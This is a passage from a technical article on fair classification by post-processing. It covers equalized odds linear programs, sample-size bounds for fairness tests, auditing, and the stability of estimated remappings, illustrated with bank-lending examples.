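A small tolerance helps much more here than with yes-or-no outputs, where the lottery disappeared only at 0.25. At α = 0.07, the best rule approves everyone with a high or middle score in both groups, with an error rate of 24.3% and no lottery. Cruz and Hardt show a similar example in which a tolerance of 0.05 is enough to end the randomization.

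With a finite score, the curves are no longer continuous, so one threshold per group may not be enough even for equal opportunity. In the example, the best solution approves 84% of group 1's middle-scoring applicants by lottery. Exact equalized odds can require three thresholds in one group if the common point lies strictly inside that group's hull.

Cruz and Hardt released their version as free software in the Python package *error-parity*. According to its PyPI page, the package computes each group's curve and hull, solves the linear program, and then builds thresholds that match the solution, randomizing where necessary.

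### How much an imperfect score costs

The program finds the best fair use of a given score, but a better score might allow a better fair rule. Hardt and colleagues measured the possible loss against an ideal score, the true probability that a person's outcome is 1 given all their features and their group. They first proved that the best fair rule of any kind needs only this ideal score and the group. People in one group with the same ideal score are equally likely to repay, so a rule that treats them differently can be replaced with one that gives them all their average treatment, without changing any error rate.

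Next they defined the conditional Kolmogorov distance, D, between the real score and the ideal one. For each cell and each threshold, take the share of people above the threshold on the real score and the share above it on the ideal score. D is the largest difference between the two shares. For a loss between 0 and 1, they proved that

loss of the best fair rule using the real score ≤ loss of the best fair rule + 2√2 × D

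The proof bounds how far the best fair point has to move when the real hulls replace the ideal ones. Each coordinate of a point on an ideal curve moves by at most D, so each group's real hull contains a point within √2 × D of the best fair point. Equalized odds needs a point common to both groups, but these points may differ. Hardt and colleagues therefore draw a line from one group's point to (0, 0) and a line from the other's to (1, 1). Each line stays inside its own group's hull, so both groups can reach the point where the lines cross. Hardt and colleagues show that this point is within 2D of the best fair point. The loss changes by at most √2 times the distance moved, so it rises by at most 2√2 × D.

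For D = 0.02, the bound on the extra loss is about 0.057, which is cautious. With two groups, the extra loss is at most D, or 0.02, because the common point can always be chosen so that neither rate moves by more than D, and the weights on the two rates in the expected loss add up to at most 1.

The bound is useful only when the score is close to ideal. In Woodworth and colleagues' example, where the classifier outputs only the group, D is 0.9 and the bound allows almost any loss. Cruz and Hardt think post-processing did well in their experiments because methods such as gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, produce nearly ideal scores.

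Their comparison also relied on a step they call unprocessing, which solves the same program with no limit on unfairness. Unprocessing a model trained under a fairness constraint shows how accurate its scores could be without the constraint. They could then pick the model with the most accurate scores, whatever its training method, and correct that one.

The theorem covers errors in the score but not errors from sampling. Both sides of the inequality assume that the lender knows the population's true rates when it chooses its thresholds. A lender with the ideal score has D = 0, but if it estimates the curves from a few hundred people, it will still choose the wrong thresholds and the groups will end up at different points. More data for estimating the curves would not improve a poor score. Cruz and Hardt's main experiments reveal little about sampling error, because their five census data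 sets had between 0.6 and 2.3 million rows, and they used a fifth of the rows to fit the thresholds.

### Optimizing over operating points

More recent work optimizes the groups' points directly. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, first find the best point for each group inside its hull and then build a classifier that reaches it. For equalized odds, their program is essentially the one above, with weights on the corners of hulls estimated from a sample. *Happiness as a Measure of Fairness* (2025) also reduces the choice of a group-dependent correction to a linear program.

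Jiang and Dobriban's main addition is to handle criteria that are not linear in the rates. Predictive parity, for example, requires that the same share of approved people repay in each group. If a share π of a group would repay, that figure is

π TPR / (π TPR + (1 − π) FPR)

which is a ratio of two unknown quantities. They pick a central value q and require every group's ratio to be within half the tolerance of it. Once q is fixed, multiplying by the denominator turns the upper limit into

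π TPR ≤ (q + α/2) × (π TPR + (1 − π) FPR)

This is linear, and so is the lower limit. The method solves a linear program for each value of q on a grid and keeps the best result. If no solution exists, it loosens all the tolerances by the smallest common factor that allows one.

They also argue that Hardt and colleagues limited the points a classifier could reach by treating label flipping and threshold search separately. Flipping yes-or-no outputs does limit those points, but mixtures of thresholds already reach the whole hull.

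In their main experiment they imposed demographic parity, equal true positive rates, equal false positive rates and predictive parity at once, each with a tolerance of 0.05. Accuracy fell from 68% to 61% on the COMPAS recidivism data, and from 79% to 69% on census income data with five groups. An oracle that chose its solution using the test data reached 62% and 69%, so nearly all the loss came from the constraints. A harder combination replaced demographic parity and equal false positive rates with equal default rates among refused applicants (in lending terms). It cut accuracy on the income data from 78% to 57%, even with a looser tolerance of 0.10.

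Jiang and Dobriban report that the method changed only about 6% of decisions on COMPAS and 3% on the income data, but these changes are relative to a rule that already uses adjusted thresholds. The share of decisions changed from the original classifier must be higher, because accuracy cannot fall by 10 percentage points unless at least 10% of decisions change.

The average gap in predictive parity on the test data was 0.07 for both data sets, above the limit of 0.05. Jiang and Dobriban count the limit as met because the excess is within two standard deviations over 50 random splits of the data. They expect the gap to stay closer to the limit with a better-trained score and a larger sample for fitting the correction.

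## Estimating the program from labelled samples

The programs so far take group-conditional rates as known inputs. In 2016, Hardt and colleagues chose to "ignore the effect of finite sample perturbations", which makes the method easier to follow. Woodworth and colleagues dropped this simplification in 2017. They worked out how many labelled people are needed to detect unfairness, and what a bank can guarantee about a classifier it has both trained and corrected on a sample.

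### Why exact equality is out of reach

No sample can show that two groups have exactly equal rates, because a small enough difference will always go undetected. For example, if two rates near one half differ by 0.001, a 95% confidence interval needs about 1.9 million people in each cell to distinguish that difference from zero.

A classifier that makes fixed decisions usually cannot equalize the rates on the sample either. Cells of 2 and 3 people can share only the rates 0 and 1, and larger cells do not necessarily help. Cells of 400 and 199 people also share only 0 and 1, because the two numbers have no common factor. A remapping uses mixing probabilities, so the empirical program can always equalize the sample rates. The population rates will still differ by the sampling error.

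Woodworth and colleagues therefore allow a gap of up to α, and they measure it with rates within cells so that people in a rare cell have the same protection as everyone else. These rates take more samples to estimate than population shares do. Eight population shares describe the joint distribution of output, group and outcome, and about 400 people are enough to estimate any one of them to within 0.05. But a rate within a cell is estimated only from the people in that cell. If the cell holds 5% of the population, a sample of 400 contains about 20 people from it, and the estimated rate can easily be off by 0.2.

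### One bound for every remapping

A bank that fits a remapping to a sample picks, from infinitely many candidates, the one that performs best on that sample. This tends to favour remappings that look good only because of sampling error. For a yes-or-no classifier, however, a short calculation shows that the search does little harm.

Let r be the base classifier's true approval rate in a cell and r̂ its estimate from the sample. A remapping with mixing probabilities u and v gives the cell a new rate of ru + (1 − r)v. Rearranged, the true new rate and its estimate are

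v + (u − v) r and v + (u − v) r̂

The difference between them is (u − v)(r̂ − r), so the size of the error after remapping is |u − v| times that of the error in the estimated rate. Since u and v are probabilities, |u − v| is at most 1, and remapping never increases the error.

In the first bank example, u was 1 and v was 0.2, so an error of 0.05 in group 1's true positive rate became an error of 0.04 after the correction. In the equalized odds example, 85% of any error carries over for group 0 and 78% for group 1. If a remapping ignores the base output, u = v and no error carries over, because the bank sets its approval rate directly.

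Suppose all four estimated rates are within t of the truth. Then every remapping's new rates are within t of their estimates, and its unfairness in the population is within 2t of its unfairness on the sample. This holds for all remappings at once, however many the bank compared. If each mistake adds a loss of 1, the expected loss is a weighted sum of the eight population shares with weights between 0 and 1, so the error in any remapping's estimated loss is at most the sum of the absolute errors in the shares. Woodworth and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a longer argument that treats each remapping as a random mixture of 16 deterministic rules.

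These bounds lead to a guarantee for the empirical program. Suppose the bank sets the tolerance at 2t. The best exactly fair remapping has a sample unfairness of at most 2t, so it lies in the feasible region, and the program's solution must have a sample loss at least as low. The solution's own sample unfairness is also at most 2t, so its population unfairness is at most 4t. Its excess loss is at most twice the largest error in estimating a remapping's loss. With a tolerance of zero, the best fair remapping would usually fail the sample's constraints, and the comparison would break down. (A bank that must stay below a fixed limit needs the opposite adjustment, a safety margin.)

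### A test for unfairness and its sample size

Woodworth and colleagues also propose a test that flags a classifier if its sample unfairness exceeds α/2. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the test gives the right verdict on a classifier with no unfairness and on one with an unfairness of α or more, provided that

n > 16 ln(32/δ) / (α² × min P(Y = y, A = a))

where the minimum is the share of the rarest cell. Between 0 and α, either verdict is possible.

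With α = δ = 0.05 and a rarest cell of 5%, the formula gives about 827,000 samples. A standard survey calculation gives about 7,700. By the normal approximation, 384 people are enough to estimate a rate to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, and a sample of 7,700 contains about that many from the rarest cell. Four changes account for the difference, a factor of about 108.

| Change to the calculation | Factor | Samples |
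|---|---|---|
| Start: the cell's own rate within 0.05, by the normal approximation | | 7,700 |
| Require the rate to be within 0.0125 | 16 | 123,000 |
| Use Hoeffding's inequality instead of the normal approximation | 1.9 | 236,000 |
| Cover all four cells and every way the test can fail | 1.75 | 414,000 |
| Allow for cells with only half the expected number of people | 2 | 827,000 |

The factor of 16 reflects the harder task of distinguishing an unfairness of 0 from one of 0.05. The test's threshold is halfway between them, so the estimated gap can be off by at most 0.025. The gap depends on two estimated rates, and each is allowed half of this error, or 0.0125.

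The other factors are large mostly because the proof is conservative. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that an average falls far from its expected value at any sample size, but it is looser than the normal approximation when the sample is large. Under the normal approximation, the same test applied to one gap would need about 31,000 samples if the other group's cell is large and about 61,000 if it is equally rare. A bank can therefore treat 827,000 samples as enough, though probably far more than it needs. All of these sample sizes are proportional to 1/α² and inversely proportional to the smallest cell's share of the population, so a 1% cell needs five times as many samples as a 5% cell.

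### Rare cells

Woodworth and colleagues regard the dependence on the rarest cell as unavoidable, and as a reason to collect more data on minorities. Oversampling solves only part of the problem, because a bank can recruit more people from a small group but cannot select them by an outcome that has not happened yet. If 5% of a group default, the bank needs labelled records of about 7,700 of its members to find 384 defaulters.

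Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, a study of fairness audits for medical risk models, also point out that the effective sample for equalized odds is the number of positive cases in the smaller cell. They add that a clean audit result looks the same whether the groups are treated alike or one of them was too small for the test to detect anything. In their synthetic data, the rank correlation between the size of a gap and whether it was statistically significant was only 0.56. It rose to 0.78 when they divided each gap by the smallest gap that the audit could detect.

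Published audits can rest on very few people. In *Same Model, Different People* (2026), a comparison of true positive rates by race on diabetes data uses 43 positive cases in one group and 31 in the other. With rates near one half, the 95% margin of error for a gap between groups of these sizes is about 0.23. Of 60 pass-or-fail verdicts against a limit of 0.05, 17 had a sampling interval that contained the limit, so those verdicts were inconclusive. Running the same model under different numerical settings reversed 6 of these 17 verdicts and none of the other 43.

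Some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated this limit for demographic parity in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*. If a classifier refuses 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members, all refused, before their test finds that it is at a disadvantage. This is roughly because 35 applicants who each face a 90% chance of refusal will all be refused about 2.5% of the time. If the classifier refuses half of all applicants, the test can find a disadvantage in a group of 10, but only if at least 9 members were refused. The same difficulty arises under equalized odds for each cell, which contains the people who share both a group and an outcome.

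*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends reporting such groups as unresolved and lists possible responses, including collecting more data and pooling groups. If there are other grounds to suspect harm, it recommends examining how the decisions are made, including which features the procedure uses. The empirical program has no equivalent of "unresolved". It treats a rate estimated from 31 people the same as one estimated from 31,000, and if the estimate is wrong, the bank changes decisions to close a gap that may not exist.

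### What an outside auditor needs

*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) compares how many samples two established approaches need to audit demographic parity when the model's owner only answers queries. The first approach reconstructs the model from its answers and then measures the copy, which takes on the order of d/ε² samples for an accuracy of ε. Here d is the complexity of the model class, commonly its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. The second estimates each group's approval rate directly, which takes on the order of k/ε² samples for k groups, whatever the model class. With two groups and a complexity of 100, reconstruction takes roughly 50 times as many samples, ignoring constants.

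In the paper's own method, the owner sees one person from each group at a time and reveals only the difference between the two decisions. Averaging these differences over many pairs estimates the gap between the groups without revealing the individual decisions. The upper bound on the number of queries grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε², but it also grows with a complexity measure of the class, so the advantage depends on how complex the class is.

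The complexity of the model class also matters again if the owner may replace the model after the audit. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) requires the auditor to find a model in the owner's new class that has the same demographic parity gap as the old one. The number of samples needed is proportional to the class's SP dimension, which is never larger than its VC dimension. For a finite class, the paper's upper bound grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so the bound for a million candidates is about 3.7 times the bound for one.

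These results all concern demographic parity, for which an auditor needs only the model's decisions. Equalized odds also requires the true outcomes, which are often harder to obtain.

### Training under a constraint, then correcting

A bank that trains its own classifier also searches through a class of models, and the argument about u and v does not cover this search. Each candidate model has its own rates and sampling errors, and a large enough class will contain unfair models that look fair on the sample. Woodworth and colleagues deal with this by splitting the labelled data in half.

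1. On the first half, the bank finds the classifier with the fewest mistakes among those in the class whose sample unfairness is below a small tolerance.
2. On the second half, it solves the empirical program for that classifier, again with a small tolerance, and uses the resulting remapping.

Their theorem compares the result with the best exactly fair classifier in the whole class, a more demanding benchmark than the best fair remapping of one classifier. With probability at least 1 − δ, and with suitable tolerances,

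excess loss ≤ C₁ × max √((d + ln(1/δ)) / (n P(Y = y, A = a)))

unfairness ≤ C₂ × max √(ln(1/δ) / (n P(Y = y, A = a)))

where d is the VC dimension of the class, the maximum is over the four cells, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The excess loss depends on the complexity of the class, but the unfairness does not. Ensuring that the unfairness is at most α takes a number of samples proportional to 1/(α² × the share of the rarest cell), which is also how the sample size for the test grows. The paper does not give values for the constants, so the theorem shows how the requirement grows but does not provide a number to plan with.

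The unfairness bound does not depend on d because the second half of the data was not used to choose the classifier. The classifier is already fixed, so only four rates need estimating, and the error in those estimates limits the error for every remapping. The bank chose the classifier partly because it looked fair on the first half, so its rates on that half understate its unfairness.

Woodworth and colleagues prove with an example that the first step is not enough by itself. One candidate in the class is exactly fair and makes occasional mistakes in every cell. All the others make mistakes only in the rarest cell, and at the same low rate, so they are unfair to the people in it. If there are many of them, at least one will probably make no mistakes on the sample. It then appears to be error-free and exactly fair, so the bank selects it. With 10,000 samples and a rarest cell of 5%, the theorem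 gives an unfairness of at least 0.008 for a class of 1,001 candidates and 0.018 for about a million, with probability at least one half. These gaps are small and shrink in proportion to 1/n, while the upper bound for the first step shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. The example proves that the unfairness can grow with the size of the class, but not that it grows as fast as the upper bound allows.

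If a classifier is better than chance in both groups and has an unfairness of α, exact correction raises its error rate by at most α. This is because the point given by the higher of the two false positive rates and the lower of the two true positive rates lies in both groups' quadrilaterals, and reaching it changes no rate by more than α. In the earlier worked example, with an unfairness of 0.25, this point is (0.30, 0.60) and has an error rate of 35%, compared with 23.8% before correction. The program finds a fair solution with a lower error rate, 28.7%. Correction therefore adds little error to a classifier that is already nearly fair, but may add a lot to a very unfair one.

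The procedure's main weakness is that it requires finding the classifier with the fewest mistakes, which is intractable for almost every interesting class, even without a fairness condition. Woodworth and colleagues show that, under a common assumption in complexity theory, the problem stays hard for linear models with a standard substitute for the number of mistakes. They propose a weaker criterion, equalized correlations, which constrains only the covariances between prediction, group and outcome. For linear models and squared error, the best model under this criterion can be computed from the best unconstrained model, the group and a few covariances, so correcting the model after training works as well as imposing the criterion during training.

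### Correction after training or constraints during it

Woodworth and colleagues conclude that fairness has to be part of the training. In their counterexample, described earlier, the most accurate binary classifier outputs the group, which matches the outcome for 95% of people, and ignores a feature that matches it for 90%. Post-hoc correction then turns this classifier into a constant predictor.

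A score would keep the information in the feature. In group 1, the true probability of a positive outcome is 0.994 for people with the feature and 0.679 for people without it. In group 0, the probabilities are 0.321 and 0.006. With a threshold of 0.5 for both groups, the bank approves everyone in group 1 and no one in group 0. With a threshold of 0.8 in group 1 and 0.1 in group 0, it approves exactly the people who have the feature, which is the accurate fair rule. Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness*, read the counterexample as a reason to correct scores instead of decisions.

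But a score can also fail if the class of models is too restricted. In another example from Woodworth and colleagues, a linear model is restricted to one input. The best such model uses the group and gives everyone a score of 0.05 or 0.95. After correction, everyone gets 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25. A fair model that uses the feature instead has a squared error of 0.09.

Cruz and Hardt tested whether such failures occur in practice. They compared four standard learning algorithms and 16 combinations of these with methods that act before or during training. They trained each of these 20 methods 50 times with random settings on each of five census data sets, which gave 1,000 models per data set. The groups were four racial categories, and the criterion was equalized odds. They trained on 60% of the data. On another 20%, they picked the model that was most accurate after unprocessing,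 without regard to fairness, and solved the linear program for it at every tolerance in steps of 0.01. They compared the corrected versions with all 1,000 original models on the remaining 20%.

The corrected versions matched or beat the other models at every level of unfairness, within 95% confidence intervals. Cruz and Hardt found the same pattern when they kept only the two largest groups, and on a sixth data set from a medical survey. They conclude that the counterexamples do not arise in these data.

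Their result does not show that methods that act before or during training are useless. On three of the five census data sets, the model they picked combined gradient boosting with one of these methods, which acted before training in two cases and during training in one. Some of these methods also reached higher test accuracy than plain gradient boosting, possibly because they used much more computing time. The data sets are all tabular and mostly very large, so the experiment gives little evidence about images or text, or about a bank with a few thousand records.

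Hardt and colleagues' guarantee requires a score close to the true probabilities, which nobody can learn in general from a reasonable amount of data. Globus-Harris and colleagues replace this requirement with a weaker condition, multicalibration, under which the score must be right on average within many overlapping sets of people, including the sets that each model in a chosen class would approve. The one-input score above violates this condition because, among people with a score of 0.95, those without the feature have a true probability of only 0.679.

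Correcting a multicalibrated score provably gives a classifier nearly as accurate as the best fair model in the class. If the calibration error is e, the classifier's error rate exceeds that model's by at most 4√e + 5e, so a calibration error of 0.0001 allows about 4 extra percentage points. Learning such a score takes about as much data and computation as training one fair model directly, but the same score can then be reused for different fairness criteria and tolerances. Training the score, rather than correcting it, is therefore the step that needs more data as the class becomes more complex.

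The guarantee is weaker than it looks for small groups because Globus-Harris and colleagues multiply each group's gap by the cell's share of the population, the kind of measure Woodworth and colleagues warned against. With a limit of 0.01, the highest in their main experiment, a cell with 5% of the population can have a false positive rate that differs from the overall rate by as much as 0.20. They justify the weighting by noting that rates in small groups are hard to estimate. In the experiment, which used Pennsylvania census data, they corrected an ordinary gradient boosting score without making it multicalibrated, and the correction still met the limit.

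*Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (2025) proves that correcting a model after training is minimax optimal for regression under demographic parity, meaning roughly that no other method has a better worst-case error rate as the sample grows. It concludes that practitioners can concentrate on improving ordinary regression. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* tested a combination similar to the two-step procedure, training models under an equalized odds constraint until the gap fell below a set level and then correcting them. On two tabular data sets, the combination generally performed between the two methods used alone.

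The procedure of Woodworth and colleagues also ends with the empirical program, so the disagreement is mostly about what should happen before the correction. A bank that trains its own model on plenty of tabular data can reasonably start with the most accurate score it can get. A bank that receives only yes-or-no decisions from a vendor cannot use either reply, and the counterexample still applies.

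## How the solution moves when an estimated rate is wrong

Sampling error can add only limited unfairness to any one remapping, but it also affects which remapping the bank ends up with. In the worked example for equalized odds, how much the remapping changes depends on which estimate is wrong.

### A wrong true positive rate

The classifier in that example had false and true positive rates of 0.10 and 0.60 in group 0, and 0.30 and 0.85 in group 1, with a quarter of the people in each cell. Suppose we estimate group 1's true positive rate as 0.80 and everything else correctly. The edges of the two estimated quadrilaterals then cross at (0.25, 0.667) instead of (0.233, 0.659). The bank keeps 83.3% of group 1's approvals and expects a true positive rate of 0.667 in both groups. Group 0's rate is 0.667, but group 1's is 83.3% of 0.85, or 0.708, so the true positive rates differ by 0.042.

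| Estimated TPR, group 1 | Approvals kept, group 1 (u₁) | Refusals reversed, group 0 (v₀) | Error rate the bank expects | Actual error rate | Actual gap in TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.833 | 0.167 | 29.2% | 28.1% | 0.042 |
| 0.85 (correct) | 0.775 | 0.147 | 28.7% | 28.7% | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.725 | 0.130 | 28.3% | 29.2% | 0.036 |

With the estimate of 0.80, the bank's actual error rate is 28.1%. The lowest rate any fair remapping can reach is 28.7%, so the bank does better only because its rule breaks the fairness constraint. With an estimate of 0.90, the rule is also unfair, and it makes more mistakes than the best fair one.

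The remapping moves smoothly in this case. While the solution stays at the same corner, with u₀ = 1 and v₁ = 0, the two fairness equations give

u₁ = (TPR₀ − FPR₀) / [(1 − FPR₀) TPR₁ − (1 − TPR₀) FPR₁]

Here the numerator is 0.50 and the denominator 0.645. An error of 0.01 in group 1's true positive rate moves u₁ by about 0.011.

### A wrong share of good borrowers

Now suppose the bank knows all four rates exactly but has to estimate the share of applicants who would repay. Exact equalized odds puts both groups at the same point in the square, so only the overall share, p, matters. A rule at (FPR, TPR) makes mistakes on a fraction (1 − p) FPR + p (1 − TPR) of the applicants, and refusing everybody makes mistakes on a fraction p.

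| Share who would repay | Error rate of the mixed rule (0.233, 0.659) | Error rate of refusing everybody | Best fair rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 26.0% | 25.0% | Refuse everybody |
| 26.1% (6/23) | 26.1% | 26.1% | Tie |
| 27% | 26.2% | 27.0% | Mixed rule |

As the share of applicants who would repay falls past 6/23, the lowest achievable error rate changes continuously, but the best rule jumps from the mixed rule to lending to nobody. If 27% of 1,000 applicants would repay, the mixed rule approves 178 people who would repay and 170 who would default. Refusing everybody makes only 8 more mistakes, but it denies loans to all 348 of those people.

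A bank near the tie cannot rely on its sample to choose between the two rules. If the true share is 27%, about a quarter of samples of 1,000 people will give an estimate below 26.1%, and a bank with such a sample will refuse everybody. Refusing everybody is exactly fair and has an excess loss of only 0.008, so neither of the usual measures shows how much the sampling error changed the bank's decisions.

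### Why the minimum loss is stable

Suppose every estimated rate is within t of the truth, the bank knows the cell shares, and each mistake costs 1. Under the true rates, the best fair remapping puts both groups at one point. Under the estimated rates, the same remapping puts them at two points, each within t of the true point in both false positive rate and true positive rate. The groups can still share the point with the higher of the two false positive rates and the lower of the two true positive rates, as with the nearly fair classifiers earlier. If that point falls below the diagonal, they can share a point on the diagonal instead. Neither rate is then more than t from its true value, so the estimated minimum is at most t above the true minimum. The same argument with the true and estimated rates exchanged shows that it is at most t below.

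In the first table, an error of 0.05 in one rate changed the expected error rate by only half a percentage point. The earlier bound on estimated losses also limits the effect of errors in the cell shares.

When the bank estimates only the objective, the estimated minimum also tends to be too low. Suppose the true share is 26%, and the sample share is equally likely to be 25% or 27%. The estimated minimum is then 25.0% or 26.2%, which averages 25.6%, while the true minimum is 26.0%. The estimate is too low because the bank picks whichever rule looks best on its sample, even though the estimated loss of any one rule is right on average.

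*Bias Reduction in Sample-Based Optimization* (2021) describes this downward bias as well known. The bias shrinks steadily as the sample grows, but in the paper's experiments it often shrank slowly and could still matter in large samples. *Validating Sample Average Approximation Solutions with Negatively Dependent Batches* (2014) uses the bias to estimate a lower bound on the true minimum, by solving the same problem on several independent batches of data and averaging the estimated minimums.

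The argument fails when the constraints are also estimated, because each sample then allows a different set of rules. In the first table, the two wrong estimates of group 1's true positive rate give expected error rates of 29.2% and 28.3%, which average slightly above the true minimum of 28.7%. A bank that estimates the whole program therefore cannot assume that its expected loss is either too low or too high.

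### Ties and near-parallel edges

At a share of exactly 6/23, the lines of equal loss are parallel to an edge of the feasible region. Every random mixture of the mixed rule and refusing everybody then has the same loss, so which of these rules the bank gets depends on the solver's method. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* notes that the program may have several solutions, and its analysis assumes that the method returns a constant rule, such as refusing everybody, whenever one is optimal.

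The remapping can also be unstable without a tie if the two edges that meet at the solution are nearly parallel. This happens when the classifier is only slightly better than chance, because both quadrilaterals are then thin and lie along the diagonal. Suppose the false and true positive rates are 0.40 and 0.45 in group 0 and 0.60 and 0.65 in group 1, with equal cells as before. The denominator in the formula for u₁ falls from 0.645 to 0.06, so an error of 0.01 in group 1's true positive rate moves u₁ by about 0.08.

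If the sample estimate of that rate is 0.63, 0.65 or 0.67, the bank reverses 36%, 17% or 3% of the refusals in group 0, respectively. In the first example, errors of the same size would keep this figure between 14% and 15.5%. The expected error rate for the weak classifier hardly changes (48.5%, 47.9% and 47.6%), and the deployed gap never exceeds the error in the estimated rate. Very different lotteries perform almost equally well because the weak classifier makes so little difference to the outcome.

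### Classical stability theorems

Hoffman (1952), in *On Approximate Solutions of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, proved that if a system of linear inequalities has a solution, then any point that almost satisfies the system is close to a solution. The distance to the nearest solution is at most a constant times the violation, and the constant depends only on the coefficients that multiply the unknowns. The theorem applies to the fairness program because that program always has a solution.

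The constant can be large, however. The remapping that the bank chose with the estimate of 0.80 breaks the true constraint by 0.042, and some exactly fair remapping differs from it by at most 0.047 in each probability, about 1.1 times the violation. For the weak classifier, the remapping fitted with the estimate of 0.63 breaks the constraint by 0.02, but every exactly fair remapping differs from it by at least 0.14 in some probability, 7 times the violation.

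Hoffman's theorem covers only feasible points. *A Characterization of Stability in Linear Programming* (Robinson, 1977) covers optimal solutions and allows small errors anywhere in the program's data. Its condition involves the dual program, which has one variable for each constraint, measuring how fast the minimum loss would fall if the bank loosened that constraint. Robinson proved that the optimal solutions of the original and dual programs are stable under every small error if and only if both sets of solutions are bounded. The distance from any optimal solution of the perturbed program to the nearest optimal solution of the original is then at most a constant times the size of the error.

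The equalized odds program almost always meets this condition. The mixing probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the set of solutions is bounded. The optimal dual variables are bounded if the two fairness equations differ and some fair remapping has every probability strictly between 0 and 1. Approving everybody with probability one half is such a remapping, whatever the rates, and the equations differ unless the classifier's output is uninformative in both groups.

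The jump at 6/23 is consistent with the theorem. At that share, refusing everybody and the mixed rule are tied as solutions of the original program, so a small error moves the bank from one solution to the other. At a share of 27%, only the mixed rule is optimal. The theorem then covers only errors too small to reach the tie, which is 0.9 percentage points away.

*The Linear Programming Approach to Partially Identified Models* (Voronin, 2025) gives an example of what can happen without this kind of stability. The program minimises x subject to y ≥ (1 + b)x, y ≤ x and −1 ≤ x ≤ 1. If b is 0, the first two constraints reduce to y = x, and the minimum is −1. If the estimate of b is even slightly negative, no negative x satisfies both constraints, and the minimum jumps to 0. About half of all samples give the wrong answer, however large the samples are. The equalized odds program cannot fail in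 this way, because approving everybody with probability one half satisfies the constraints for any rates, true or estimated, and these probabilities can be changed slightly in any direction that keeps the odds equal.

### Limit laws

Stability theorems bound the size of the error, while limit laws describe its distribution as the sample grows. In *Limit Laws for Empirical Optimal Solutions in Stochastic Linear Programs*, Klatt, Munk and Zemel (2020) proved such laws for programs that minimise c·x subject to Ax = b and x ≥ 0, where only b is estimated.

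- If the solution is unique and nondegenerate, meaning that no more constraints hold with equality than it takes to fix the corner, the error in the estimated solution is a linear function of the error in b. It is therefore approximately normal when the error in b is.
- If the solution is unique but degenerate, the error follows a different linear function depending on the direction of the sampling error, so its limit is generally not normal.
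- The error in the minimum value converges to the largest of several linear functions, one for each optimal corner of the dual program. It is normal in the limit if there is only one such corner.

When there are several solutions, the set of estimated solutions approaches the set of true ones at the same rate as the estimate of b approaches b.

The equalized odds program has its estimates in the wrong places for these laws. Its right-hand sides are zeros and ones, which the bank knows, while the objective and the matrix A contain the sample rates. (The transport program for equal selection rates in *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing* (2022) is closer to their setting, because there the estimated quantities are the group distributions.)

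In the worked example, the solution is unique and nondegenerate, and u₁ is a smooth function of the four rates, so it is approximately normal in large samples. With 1,000 people, 250 in each cell, its standard error is about 0.047, which gives a 95% range of roughly 0.68 to 0.87. The range for v₀ is about 0.07 to 0.22, so a bank with this much data knows only roughly what share of group 0's refusals it should reverse.

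The solution is degenerate when the classifier is already fair, which is a common case. Suppose both groups have a false positive rate of 0.20 and a true positive rate of 0.80. The best remapping changes nothing, so all four probabilities are 0 or 1, and six constraints hold with equality at a corner that four would determine. If the sample puts group 1's true positive rate at 0.75, the bank worsens group 0's decisions to match, and if it puts the rate at 0.85, the bank worsens group 1's. Either way, the bank creates a true gap of about 0.05 and raises the error rate from 20% to about 21%. Because errors in both directions do harm, they don't cancel out, which may be part of the reason Narla found that correction often widened gaps that were already small.

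Liu, Bunea and Niles-Weed (2025), in *Beyond entropic regularization*, show the same one-sided error in a transport problem. Two samples come from the same fifty-fifty distribution, so the optimal plan moves nothing. The samples nearly always differ, so the estimated plan moves some mass, and the average error is not zero even after scaling for sample size. They replace the condition x ≥ 0 with a penalty and solve the program at full and half penalty strength. Doubling the half-strength solution and subtracting the full-strength one cancels the bias. They prove that the ordinary bootstrap, which imitates sampling by redrawing from the data, works for the combined estimate. Like Klatt and colleagues, they take A and c as known.

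An earlier paper by the same team, *Asymptotic confidence sets for random linear programs* (2023), constructs confidence sets for the solution when there may be ties. The sets contain at least one optimal solution with the stated probability, but not necessarily the same one in every sample. In a shipping example with two optimal plans, the sets covered one plan in some samples and the other in others. For the bank at 6/23, this guarantee would be of little use, because one of its two optimal solutions is to lend to nobody.

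More recent work covers programs whose objective and constraints are all estimated, but most of it concerns the minimum value rather than the solution. Budanova and Mbakop (2026), in *Inference on Linear Programs via Feasibility Testing*, list three problems with solving the empirical program: it may have no solution, its value may jump as the estimates vary, or its value may have a kink that makes the standard bootstrap fail. Only the third affects the equalized odds program, because approving nobody is always allowed and the value is continuous.

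Voronin proves that the bootstrap gives the right distribution for the estimated minimum if and only if three conditions hold. Roughly, some point must satisfy the inequalities strictly, the solution must be unique, and the constraints that hold with equality at the solution must be linearly independent. The worked example meets all three. The tie at 6/23 fails the uniqueness condition, and an already fair classifier fails the independence condition.

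Both papers offer methods that work without these conditions. Voronin penalizes constraint violations instead of forbidding them, then leaves the penalty out of the reported value. His main assumptions are that the program has a solution, that the unknowns lie within known limits, and that the estimates converge at the usual rate, all of which hold here. Budanova and Mbakop build a confidence interval by testing which values of the minimum are compatible with the data, and they assume only that the estimates are regular and the minimum is finite. A bank could use either method to put a range on the accuracy it must give up for fairness, but not to check whether the remapping it deploys is fair.

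### What a bank can check

The most direct check is to measure unfairness on labelled people whom the bank did not use to fit the remapping. The gap of 0.042 in the first table does not show up on the fitting sample, because the program sets it to zero there. The held-out sample must be large enough to detect the gap, which would be about one standard error with 250 people in each cell. If the bank averages people's approval probabilities instead of counting the lottery's actual outcomes, the standard error falls by about a quarter. The gap would then be two standard errors from zero with about 590 people per cell, instead of about 990.

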